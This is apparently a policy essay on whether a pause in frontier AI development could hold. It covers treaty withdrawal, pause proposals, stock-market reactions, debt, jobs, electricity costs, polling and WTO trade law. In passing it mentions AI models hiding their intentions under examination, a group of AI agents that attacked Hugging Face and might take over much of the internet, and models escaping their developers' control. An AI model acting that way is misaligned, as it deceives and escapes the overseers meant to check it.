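Arms-control treaties usually let members leave. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country must give three months' notice and name the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, but it decides for itself whether events meet that standard. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty on similar terms would last only while both the United States and China wanted it, since neither would restrain its own companies for long after the other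 had left. The consequences of a breach would depend on what the remaining members were willing to do, and they would most likely resume development themselves.

### A full pause or pacing

Advocates of a full pause disagree about how it should end. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for "at least 6 months". It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute behind the draft treaty, thought six months far too little and called for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide". In October 2025 a statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far surpasses humans, until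 there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and strong public support for letting them.

Amodei writes that the 2023 proposals "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act independently, and studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks there is much to learn from current models, but less time to learn it, because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

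Amodei still rejects a pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. In November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, pacing, and speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors without human help. The commercial and international pressures that he thinks make a pause infeasible would also apply to a speed limit, but probably less strongly, because companies could keep releasing better models.

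Critics doubt that Anthropic will push for a strong law. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Amodei's November outline appears more demanding, but endorsing a speed limit in principle is much easier than accepting a specific one.

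### The opposite worry

Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that governments might never lift a pause, whereas its supporters tend to fear that it would collapse early. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett expected a temporary pause to be extended by default for several reasons. If companies had to prove that a new model was safe, they might fail for decades, because a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change would join the campaign to keep the pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could let capabilities jump almost overnight, and that prospect would become more frightening the longer the pause lasted. His example is Germany, which suspended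 some of its nuclear plants for three months in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power.

He divides past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans, but the historical cases fit these groups less neatly than he suggests. He puts the 1958 halt to nuclear tests in the second group because a treaty followed in 1963, although the halt had already collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The American drilling ban fits neither group, since it lasted for decades and then lapsed.

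His argument about proof is stronger, and it has a European precedent in the seven governments that would not approve any GMO without proof that it was harmless. The Future of Life Institute's condition of broad scientific agreement has a similar problem, because a minority of sceptical scientists could keep the prohibition in force for a long time. Supporters of the condition would reply that it is meant to allow this, because nobody should build superintelligence while many experts think it could kill everyone.

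### Which forms favour collapse and which favour extension

| Form | If nobody acts | Who could end it | Cost of a breach | Greater worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's pause | Continues | The company's managers | None in law | Early collapse |
| Voluntary agreement to slow down | Continues | Any major signatory, in practice | Bad publicity | Early collapse |
| Limit on capability growth, as in the SAFE AI draft | No limit until officials set one | The officials, or a new law | Civil penalties | Early collapse |
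| Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act | New models stay unreleased | The regulator, one model at a time | Unlawful release | Extension |
| Pause written into law with no end date | Continues | Congress and the president, or a two-thirds vote in Congress | Whatever penalty the law sets | Extension |
| Treaty | Continues | The United States or China, by leaving | Whatever other members impose | Extension, then sudden collapse |

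A company pause or a voluntary agreement would continue if nobody acted, but that default matters less than it appears from the table, because the people who could end the pause would be losing money every day and would have to keep choosing not to act. A regulator who withholds approvals loses nothing by waiting and may be blamed if an approved model causes harm. Approval rules therefore make extension more likely, even when the regulator does not want a pause.

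Congress could reduce the risk of a pause being extended by setting an end date, so that supporters would have to win a new vote to keep it. But the pause would then be vulnerable to any crisis that coincided with the deadline, as the drilling ban was in September 2008.

A pause could also stay in force for years while restricting less and less. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. If that rate held for frontier AI, a developer three years from now could build an equally capable model with one-sixteenth of the computing power. A fixed cap on training runs would then allow far more capable models than intended. A pause that also stopped research would slow these efficiency gains, but it would be much harder to enforce. Regulators could instead lower the cap every year, but this would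 bring more companies under it, including smaller ones, and give more people a reason to want it lifted.

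## Pressure on an AI pause from markets, jobs and household costs

In 2008 high petrol prices turned many voters against the drilling ban, and they saw the price of petrol every time they filled up. A pause on training new AI models would not raise household bills. Existing models would keep running, so someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would keep getting the same one. The losses would be the better models, new products and economic growth that the pause prevented.

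A pause might even lower some prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that the data-centre boom has raised the price of memory chips, which also go into phones and laptops. If companies built fewer data centres during a pause, those prices would probably ease.

### What a year's delay might cost

The invisible loss could still be large. Estimates of it vary mainly because economists and AI executives disagree about how much growth AI will bring. Feng (2026), in the Yicai report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, writes that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, expects growth in output per hour worked to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10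 to 15 years. They contrast this with Amodei's suggestion that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent.

These forecasts give a rough cost for a one-year pause, assuming that American output is $33 trillion a year, shared among 135 million households, and that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. (Furman's forecast has its own baseline of 1.5 percent.) The estimate also assumes that the pause would delay all of AI's extra growth by a year.

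| Forecast | Extra growth from AI | Output lost per year | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | 1 point | $330 billion | $2,400 |
| Moll and Imas | 2 to 3 points | $660 billion to $990 billion | $4,900 to $7,300 |
| Amodei | 8 to 13 points | $2.6 trillion to $4.3 trillion | $20,000 to $32,000 |

The loss would recur every year until the economy caught up. But these figures are probably much too high, because people would keep finding new uses for existing models during a pause on training. Furman told reporters that the economy uses only a small part of what existing models can do, and that productivity would keep rising even if the models never improved. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If existing models supplied three quarters of the extra growth, Furman's forecast would imply a loss of about $600 per household.

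That is close to the extra $560 that the two-car household in the earlier example spent on petrol in 2008. A loss of the same size from a pause would create much less political pressure, because nobody could look it up. The figure is also an average, and much of the money would have gone to shareholders as profit. The calculation leaves out any benefit from making AI safer, which is the reason for pausing.

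For an AI pause, share prices are the closest equivalent to the petrol price. They change daily, the news reports them, and many Americans' retirement savings depend on them.

### The market reaction of 14 September 2026

Amodei's call for pacing came out on a Saturday, so investors could first trade on it in New York on Monday 14 September. Most of the closing prices below come from another Yicai report, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (Zheng, 2026). The figures for SoftBank and TSMC come from *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026). *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives share prices for the big cloud and internet companies, but only for Monday morning.

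| Company | Main connection to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Invests in OpenAI | −13% |
| ASML | Makes machines for producing chips | −7.3% |
| Micron | Makes memory chips | −5.3% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips | −4.8% |
| AMD | Designs chips | −4.4% |
| Nvidia | Designs most of the chips used for AI | −3.4% |
| TSMC | Manufactures chips for Nvidia and others | −1.2% |
| Amazon | Buys chips and rents out computing power | −1.6% (morning) |
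| Meta | Buys chips for its own AI | +1.4% (morning) |
| Microsoft | Buys chips and rents out computing power | +1.6% (morning) |
| Alphabet | Buys chips and owns Google | Almost +2% (morning) |

Nvidia lost about $177 billion in market value. The Nasdaq index, which contains most of the large American technology companies, fell only 0.6 percent.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Nvidia needs its customers to keep buying chips. If AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding data centres and earn money from existing ones, so their spending would fall while their revenue kept rising. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more cash.

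The split between chipmakers and their customers is better evidence than the size of the fall. Investors had other bad news that day: oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had touched 5 percent, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Such news tends to hurt shares in general, so it does not easily explain why chipmakers fell while some of their largest customers rose. The rises are less certain, because prices moved during the day. AMD was down by at least 5 percent in the morning but recovered a little by the close.

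One day's prices cannot show what a pause would cost, because investors were reacting to a change in the chance of one, and nobody knows how large they thought that change was. If the weekend's news alone moved Nvidia's shares, and it raised the chance of a serious slowdown by 10 percentage points, then investors expected such a slowdown to cut the company's value by about a third. If it raised the chance by 30 points, they expected a loss of about a ninth. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training.

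Nvidia's shares were also falling before the essay appeared. Zheng reports that they fell 8.3 percent over the five trading days after 4 September, which include the 14th, so they had already lost about 5 percent by the weekend. Worry about AI safety may explain some of that earlier fall, because the Anthropic researcher resigned that week. The $177 billion was also not unusual for Nvidia, which had gained $441.5 billion on 27 August after forecasting strong sales.

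### The rise and fall that followed

The slowdown scare did not last. *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October. Investors evidently did not expect OpenAI's September pause to start a long industry-wide halt.

Shares then fell for a different reason, as investors began to doubt that companies' spending on AI would pay off. By 8 November the shares of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, were 27 percent below their peak, and insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become far more expensive (Krugman, 2026, in *After the Bubble Bursts*). By 20 November the S&P 500 had lost more than 11 percent, or about $8 trillion.

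Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive made the fall worse. In an interview summarised in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Nvidia's 30% bounce is built on shaky ground* (2026), the economist Julia Coronado attributed the last week's losses to his resignation, interest rates, the election and cybersecurity problems linked to AI, and did not list a pause as a cause. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, its shares rose 33 percent, about ten times as much as they had fallen on 14 September, and the S&P 500 recovered around $3 trillion. Nvidia's shares fell about 8 percent the next day (Deccan Chronicle's *Huang’s Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide* (2026)).

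The two episodes hurt different companies. Shares in several hyperscalers rose when investors considered a slowdown, but hyperscaler shares as a group fell heavily when investors doubted that AI would earn enough. A short pause might look like the first episode, with lower spending and steady revenue. A long pause would look more like the second if it convinced investors that the expected revenue was not coming.

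The November fall also showed that a drop in share prices can quickly get a president's attention. Trump, who had an obvious interest in claiming credit for a rally, told CNBC that he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, and the White House confirmed that he was involved. He had also dismissed the September warnings about AI as "a hoax", so he would probably be quick to blame a pause for any fall in the market. The president, or officials who answer to him, could relax most of the possible federal limits on AI.

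### How a longer pause could spread

#### Debt

AI companies have borrowed on the assumption that their revenue will grow very fast. On 1 October 2026 the Bank of England pointed to about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far that year (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026). In November it estimated that hyperscalers alone would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The earlier figure is larger, presumably because it covers more kinds of borrower.

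Hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The off-balance-sheet commitments include leases on data centres that other companies own, and guarantees of those companies' loans. Luria's prediction seems to understate the difficulty of cutting back, because a company can stop ordering new data centres but still has to pay for the ones it has promised to use.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because AI companies invest in and buy from one another, so trouble at one can quickly reduce the income of the rest. The Bank warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A long pause would give investors a reason to lower them.

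In a severe shock, investors who had lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds, which would raise governments' borrowing costs. A pause could then face pressure from finance ministries with no stake in the AI industry. A banking crisis unrelated to oil helped to end the drilling ban in September 2008, whereas an AI pause could itself help to cause the crisis. The evidence from November is more reassuring, because the Bank found that the fall in AI shares had only limited effects on other markets.

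#### Output and jobs

A pause would probably have a modest direct effect on American output. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, around 2.5 percent of the economy. But *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that the boom in this spending has raised output by only 0.3 percent, because about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6 percent. Unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower as a result, or roughly 500,000 people.

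If the building boom ended and share prices lost their AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman says this would be "nothing resembling a recession". A pause on training alone should do less damage, since companies would still need data centres to run existing models.

Furman calculated these figures with the Federal Reserve's main economic model and cautions that it is only one model. He leaves out AI's effect on productivity and assumes that the Fed adjusts interest rates in its usual way. The boom has also pushed up interest rates, which makes it more expensive to build houses and factories. Lower rates during a pause would therefore offset part of the loss and help people taking out a mortgage.

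#### Household wealth

Shares make up 31 percent of American households' net worth, compared with 26 percent in 2000, just before the last technology boom collapsed, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). People whose shares lose value tend to spend less. Economists disagree about how much less. Econbrowser uses an estimate of 2.6 cents a year for each dollar of lost wealth. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, starts from the conventional 3 cents but reports that Furman thinks the effect since the pandemic has been only 1 cent. The choice matters a great deal:

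| Fall in share values | At 1 cent | At 2.6 cents | At 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion (first week of November 2026) | $30 billion | $78 billion | $90 billion |
| $8 trillion (6 October to 20 November) | $80 billion | $208 billion | $240 billion |
| $24 trillion (a 30 percent fall) | $240 billion | $624 billion | $720 billion |

Americans spend about $22.5 trillion a year, so even the November losses would reduce spending by only about 1 percent if they lasted. Baker thinks a 30 percent fall combined with the end of the AI investment boom would almost certainly cause a recession. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026) examine falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent and project substantial declines in household spending.

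A pause would most surely affect voters who own no shares if it caused a recession. About 42 percent of Americans own none, according to a figure Baker (2026) uses in *On the Money* to argue that a fall in the market would not hurt most people much. Many of the others own few, because the rich hold most shares. A moderate fall would therefore anger fewer people than expensive petrol did, although many of those it angered would be wealthy donors or retired people, who vote in large numbers.

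### Which companies would gain or lose

The clearest losers from a pause would be companies that sell equipment for building AI, such as Nvidia and ASML, and "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI computing power and have no large older business to fall back on. These companies would probably campaign hard against a pause, as the oil companies did against the drilling ban.

The large cloud companies have mixed interests. A pause could save them money on construction, but they also own shares in AI laboratories and have made commitments that only fast growth would justify. Several might accept a pause of a few months if it applied to their rivals too, which would leave the industry less united than the oil companies were in 2008.

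A pause would save OpenAI and Anthropic the cost of training new models, but much of their value depends on expected growth. SoftBank's 13 percent fall suggests that investors thought a slowdown would hurt OpenAI, although SoftBank owns many other things. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, and those shareholders may object if the company stops work while competitors continue.

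The effect on smaller developers is disputed. In a post that Roytburg quotes, the technology analyst Dan Ives argued that Meta and others could use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the opposite concern, that a slowdown could strengthen the frontier laboratories at a time when many other firms are trying to catch up.

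Both could be right about different kinds of pause. If a rule capped AI capabilities at the level of today's best models, smaller firms could catch up, and customers would then have more choice and probably lower prices. If every new model needed an expensive official approval, the leading companies could afford it more easily, and their existing models would stay on sale while newcomers waited. A small firm that builds products on other companies' models would be safe from sudden changes in either case, but it would lose the improvements it was counting on.

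### Electricity bills and data centres

Building AI raises one household cost, which is electricity. Data centres use large amounts of it, and in some places other customers pay part of the cost of supplying them. PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions to ensure that enough power stations will be available. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and planned data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay a good part of it.

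The effect of data centres on electricity bills varies from place to place. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Data centres raise bills most where utilities have to add power stations and lines quickly. Voters may also blame data centres for increases elsewhere, as many blamed the drilling ban for petrol prices that it hardly affected.

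Electricity bills have already influenced elections. In November 2025 voters in Georgia, a state with many new data centres and several recent price increases, elected Democrats to replace two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, stopped considering new data centres for a year, and other towns and counties have since imposed halts. Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres that December. Trump has treated opposition to AI and opposition to data centres as one cause, complaining of a "SICK conspiracy" against both after the September calls for a slowdown.

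These campaigns provide allies for an AI pause but do not amount to one, because a company refused a data centre in one town can still train a model somewhere else. A pause on training would not necessarily lower electricity bills either, because companies could use the same data centres to run existing models for more customers. It would help households with their bills only if companies also cancelled construction, which would hurt chipmakers and lenders most. Local halts are often limited to a year or less, so their supporters need to win renewals, as supporters of the drilling ban did.

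### Fears about jobs

Fear of losing work to AI is much more widespread than measured job losses. In August 2025, 71 percent of Americans told a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they worried AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Carollo and colleagues found that the effects on the labour market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed". Furman saw signs of disruption among young workers and in certain industries, but said in July 2026 that it had not spread widely. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs caused by hiring too many people during the pandemic.

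A halt to training would protect mainly the jobs that only more capable models could do, because employers could keep replacing staff with existing models, which most firms have barely begun to use. Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to support a pause, but if layoffs continued, they might decide that it had failed and demand limits on how employers use AI. They might also want it extended. A pause that ended the construction boom would put other people out of work, including electricians, who would know that the pause was the cause.

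### What the polls can show

Most American adults think that AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll of October 2026. Opinion was similar in spring 2025, when 80 percent of respondents in a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. An AI pause would therefore start with broad public agreement with its purpose, which the drilling ban had lost by the summer of 2008.

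This support has not been tested against a personal cost. Gallup asked whether people would accept slower development, which most of them would not notice, and did not mention smaller retirement savings or a weaker economy. Someone could also easily favour slower development but oppose a pause.

Another reason for caution is that polls on drilling shifted within months in 2008, and opinion on AI could move as quickly in either direction. A recession that politicians blamed on the pause would reduce support for it, while a serious AI accident would probably raise it.

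### Which pressures would grow over time

| Pressure | Effect on a pause | First weeks | After a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Against | Strong, if investors expect a long pause | Depends on news about when it will end |
| AI company debt | Against | Weak | Grows as payments fall due |
| Forgone growth | Against | Almost none | Grows, but stays hard to see |
| Electricity bills | For | Strong in some areas | Weaker if construction slows |
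| Fear for jobs | For | Strong | Probably lasts, as firms adopt existing models |
| Fear of an AI accident | For | Strong if one caused the pause | Fades unless there is another |

Falling share prices would put the most pressure on a pause at the start. Investors try to judge the whole future loss at once, so most of the fall would come when they first believed a long pause was likely. After that, prices would move mainly on new information. This could help a government that held out through the first few weeks, because voters would see that the market had stopped falling. But Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) points out that falling shares can also reduce business investment, and those cuts would take longer to appear.

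Pressure from debt, by contrast, would grow as a pause went on. A company can cover its debt payments for some months from cash or new loans, so a short pause would do little harm. Over a year or two, it would have to repay or replace loans it had taken out expecting better models and much higher sales. The Bank of England expects AI businesses to need even more finance in 2027. Companies that cut construction early would be safer than those that kept building, hoping the pause would soon end. If the pause had an end date and lenders believed it, the debts would be easier to refinance. But if the government kept postponing that date, the pause could do more damage than an open-ended one, because companies would keep spending to prepare for its end.

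Support for a pause would probably be strongest early on, because memories of an accident fade after a year without another. A pause that prevented accidents would also remove the best evidence that it was needed. Fear for jobs is the main concern that might not fade, because AI could keep changing work throughout a pause. Unless that fear sustained the pause, it would be most vulnerable after a year or two, when companies had large debts to refinance and the danger seemed less urgent.

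## Pressure on an AI pause from rival states, trade rules and courts

Foreign governments used a trade agreement to challenge Europe's GMO moratorium. A national AI pause could face a similar complaint, though a foreign government that wanted to end it quickly would probably choose tariffs. Because the United States is competing with China, any American pause would put it at a greater disadvantage the longer it lasted. American companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking competition law.

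### Which WTO agreements could apply to AI

The GMO complaint succeeded under the SPS Agreement, which forbids undue delay in approvals. That rule probably would not apply to an AI pause, because the agreement covers only measures against a short list of risks, such as pests, diseases carried by animals or plants, and contaminants in food. The GMO panel interpreted the list broadly, and a complainant might try to use it against a government that had paused AI for fear that a model could help someone engineer a pandemic. But the list requires the disease to travel in the traded product, and in this case it would not.

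Three other agreements are more relevant:

| Agreement | What it covers | AI products affected | Rule on slow approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) | Goods | Chips, servers, devices with AI built in | None specific to approvals |
| Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade | Technical rules and testing for goods | The same | Testing "as expeditiously as possible" |
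| General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) | Services | Chatbots and models that customers reach over the internet | A decision "within a reasonable period of time" |

Companies sell most AI as an online service, so the most relevant trade agreement is the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It restricts governments mainly in the sectors they have promised to open. The United States and the EU both opened computer services in the 1990s, with few limits on supply from abroad. No WTO panel has decided whether a chatbot is a computer service, but old promises can cover new technology. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings included distribution over the internet. Models that customers download are harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed whether a file sent over the internet is a good or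 a service.

The GATS rule on timely decisions is the closest equivalent to the rule against undue delay, and a stalled approval system could breach it. It is weaker, though, because the time starts to run only once an application is complete under national law, so a regulator could delay the start by repeatedly asking for more information. A regulator could also comply by refusing every application.

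Refusing everything might break a different GATS rule. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda complained about American laws against online gambling. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a complete ban on supplying a service from abroad amounts to a quota of zero, which the GATS forbids in a sector that a government has opened. The prohibition can apply even when domestic companies face the same ban. A pause that stopped only new models and left older ones on sale would less clearly count as a zero quota.

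Antigua gained little from winning its WTO case. The United States did not change its laws to comply, and in 2013 the WTO allowed Antigua to suspend protection for up to $21 million a year of American copyrights and other intellectual property, but Antigua has not done so. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite much larger penalties.

### Halting training at home and barring foreign models

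A halt on AI training at home would raise few problems under any of these agreements. WTO members promise certain treatment for foreign goods and services, but they do not promise to keep producing anything themselves. The nearest precedent is OPEC, whose members agree to limit their oil output. In 2004 Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey urged the US government to bring a WTO complaint against the OPEC countries that belonged to the WTO, but it never did.

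If a country paused only its own companies, its customers could buy better models from abroad. The paused companies would then demand that the government keep foreign models out too, and trade rules apply to such restrictions. The legally safest restriction would be a single limit for all models, wherever they were trained. A ban only on models from countries without a pause would treat WTO members differently, which the rules normally forbid.

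Even the second version has some precedent in its favor. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that did not make fishing boats protect sea turtles. It lost a WTO case in 1998 because it had applied the ban unfairly, but won in 2001 after seriously trying to negotiate an agreement and beginning to accept other countries' methods of protecting turtles. A government that barred foreign models would be in a stronger position if it had first offered other countries a joint pause.

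A government could also defend either version under the general exceptions for protecting human life and public order. These do not require the formal risk assessment that the EU lacked in the hormone case. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos and said that a government may act on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected sources. But the evidence on asbestos was far stronger than the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. A complainant would also argue that testing each model would protect people as well as a halt.

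A government cannot rely on the exceptions if it spares its own companies. The United States partly lost the gambling case because its law appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races online. A country that barred foreign models while its own laboratories used more capable ones internally would invite the same criticism.

### Security exceptions and the missing appeals court

The GATT and the GATS also let a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The exception covers nuclear materials, military supplies, and measures taken during a war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long held that no panel may review a government's use of the exception, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine, but only after checking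 for itself that an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American argument that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium, because a worldwide glut of metal was not such an emergency.

A government would have trouble fitting a safety pause into this exception unless the pause followed an international crisis or a model's attack on another country. Otherwise, a model escaping its developer's control is primarily an industrial accident. A ban aimed at Chinese models would fit more easily because the government could point to tension with China, so the exception may be more useful for competing in AI than for slowing its development.

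A WTO panel's ruling might never become binding. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has not had them since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that loses can therefore stop the case by appealing, as the United States did with the steel ruling in January 2023. The EU, China, Canada, Japan and others have set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, which the United States has not joined. A Chinese complaint against a European pause could therefore produce a binding ruling, but the United States could block a ruling against an American pause.

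A ruling would probably come too late to affect a short pause. The GMO dispute took three and a half years to reach one, longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by pacing. The undue-delay argument becomes serious only if a pause lasts well beyond its planned length.

### American pressure and the delay of the AI Act

The United States has opposed foreign technology rules mostly with tariffs and threats. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 allows it to impose tariffs on a country whose practices it considers unreasonable, without waiting for the WTO.

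In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and rules affecting American technology companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

The EU reached a trade agreement with the United States that summer. In a joint statement in August, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that the EU's digital laws were not up for negotiation. A few days later Trump threatened countries with such laws with more tariffs and limits on American chip exports. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.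 In December the US trade representative's office named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them. He could still use Section 301, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that new investigations under it would cover discrimination against American technology companies.

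Meanwhile the EU was delaying part of its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The delay covers the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps to run medical devices. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

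| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Some evidence links the delay to American pressure. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the act, but the Commission changed its position within months of the trade agreement. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering the delay under pressure from the US government and large technology companies. It quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to its digital rules.

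There were also practical reasons for a delay. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following European technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards were far behind schedule. Several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay. That September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

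The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which is probably the best evidence that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay. Most of the largest of these developers are American, and the EU would more likely have postponed their duties first if it had been acting mainly on American pressure. The US government had objected to the code of practice for these developers in April 2025, but the Commission published it in July and the duties began to apply on 2 August. The EU also fined Google almost €3 billion in September 2025 and Elon Musk's social network X €120 million in December, despite threats of retaliation. American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the missing standards and European companies' complaints seem enough to explain it.

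This is only mildly reassuring for a European AI pause. Many of the high-risk duties fall on European employers, banks and manufacturers, whereas a bar on new frontier models would mainly hurt a few American companies with strong support in Washington. European companies also depend on American chips and cloud services. Canada's retreat shows that a threat can work fast when a country sells most of its exports to the United States and the disputed measure is worth little compared with that trade.

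### What a rival gains during a pause

A country that pauses alone gives up progress and lets its competitors catch up. Trump used this argument against the September calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

By public measures, the United States has only a short lead over China. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill. In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

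The table shows how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies stopped improving theirs and Chinese companies did not. The gap is in months of progress at today's pace and is assumed to start at three months overall and six and a half in cybersecurity.

| Length of American pause | Overall, if China keeps its pace | Overall, if China slows by half | Cybersecurity, if China keeps its pace |
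|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Level | China 1.5 months behind | China 3.5 months behind |
| 6 months | China 3 months ahead | Level | China half a month behind |
| 12 months | China 9 months ahead | China 3 months ahead | China 5.5 months ahead |

The middle column may be the more realistic of the two overall estimates. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips, and some of their progress comes from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them, including Kimi's developer Moonshot, of using thousands of fake accounts to train models on Claude's answers. If American models stopped improving, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. The true American lead is also longer than three months, because the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released. Outsiders cannot say how much longer, and Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too.

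Open-weight models would also put commercial pressure on a pause. After three to six months, an American business could download a Chinese model as good as anything American companies were allowed to sell. A government could ban its use but could not recall copies people already had.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". A slowdown uses up a lead more slowly than a full stop does, but a three-month lead would still not last through a year or two of serious slowdown. His plan therefore depends on either holding China back with export controls or persuading it to slow down too.

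### China's response and contacts with the United States

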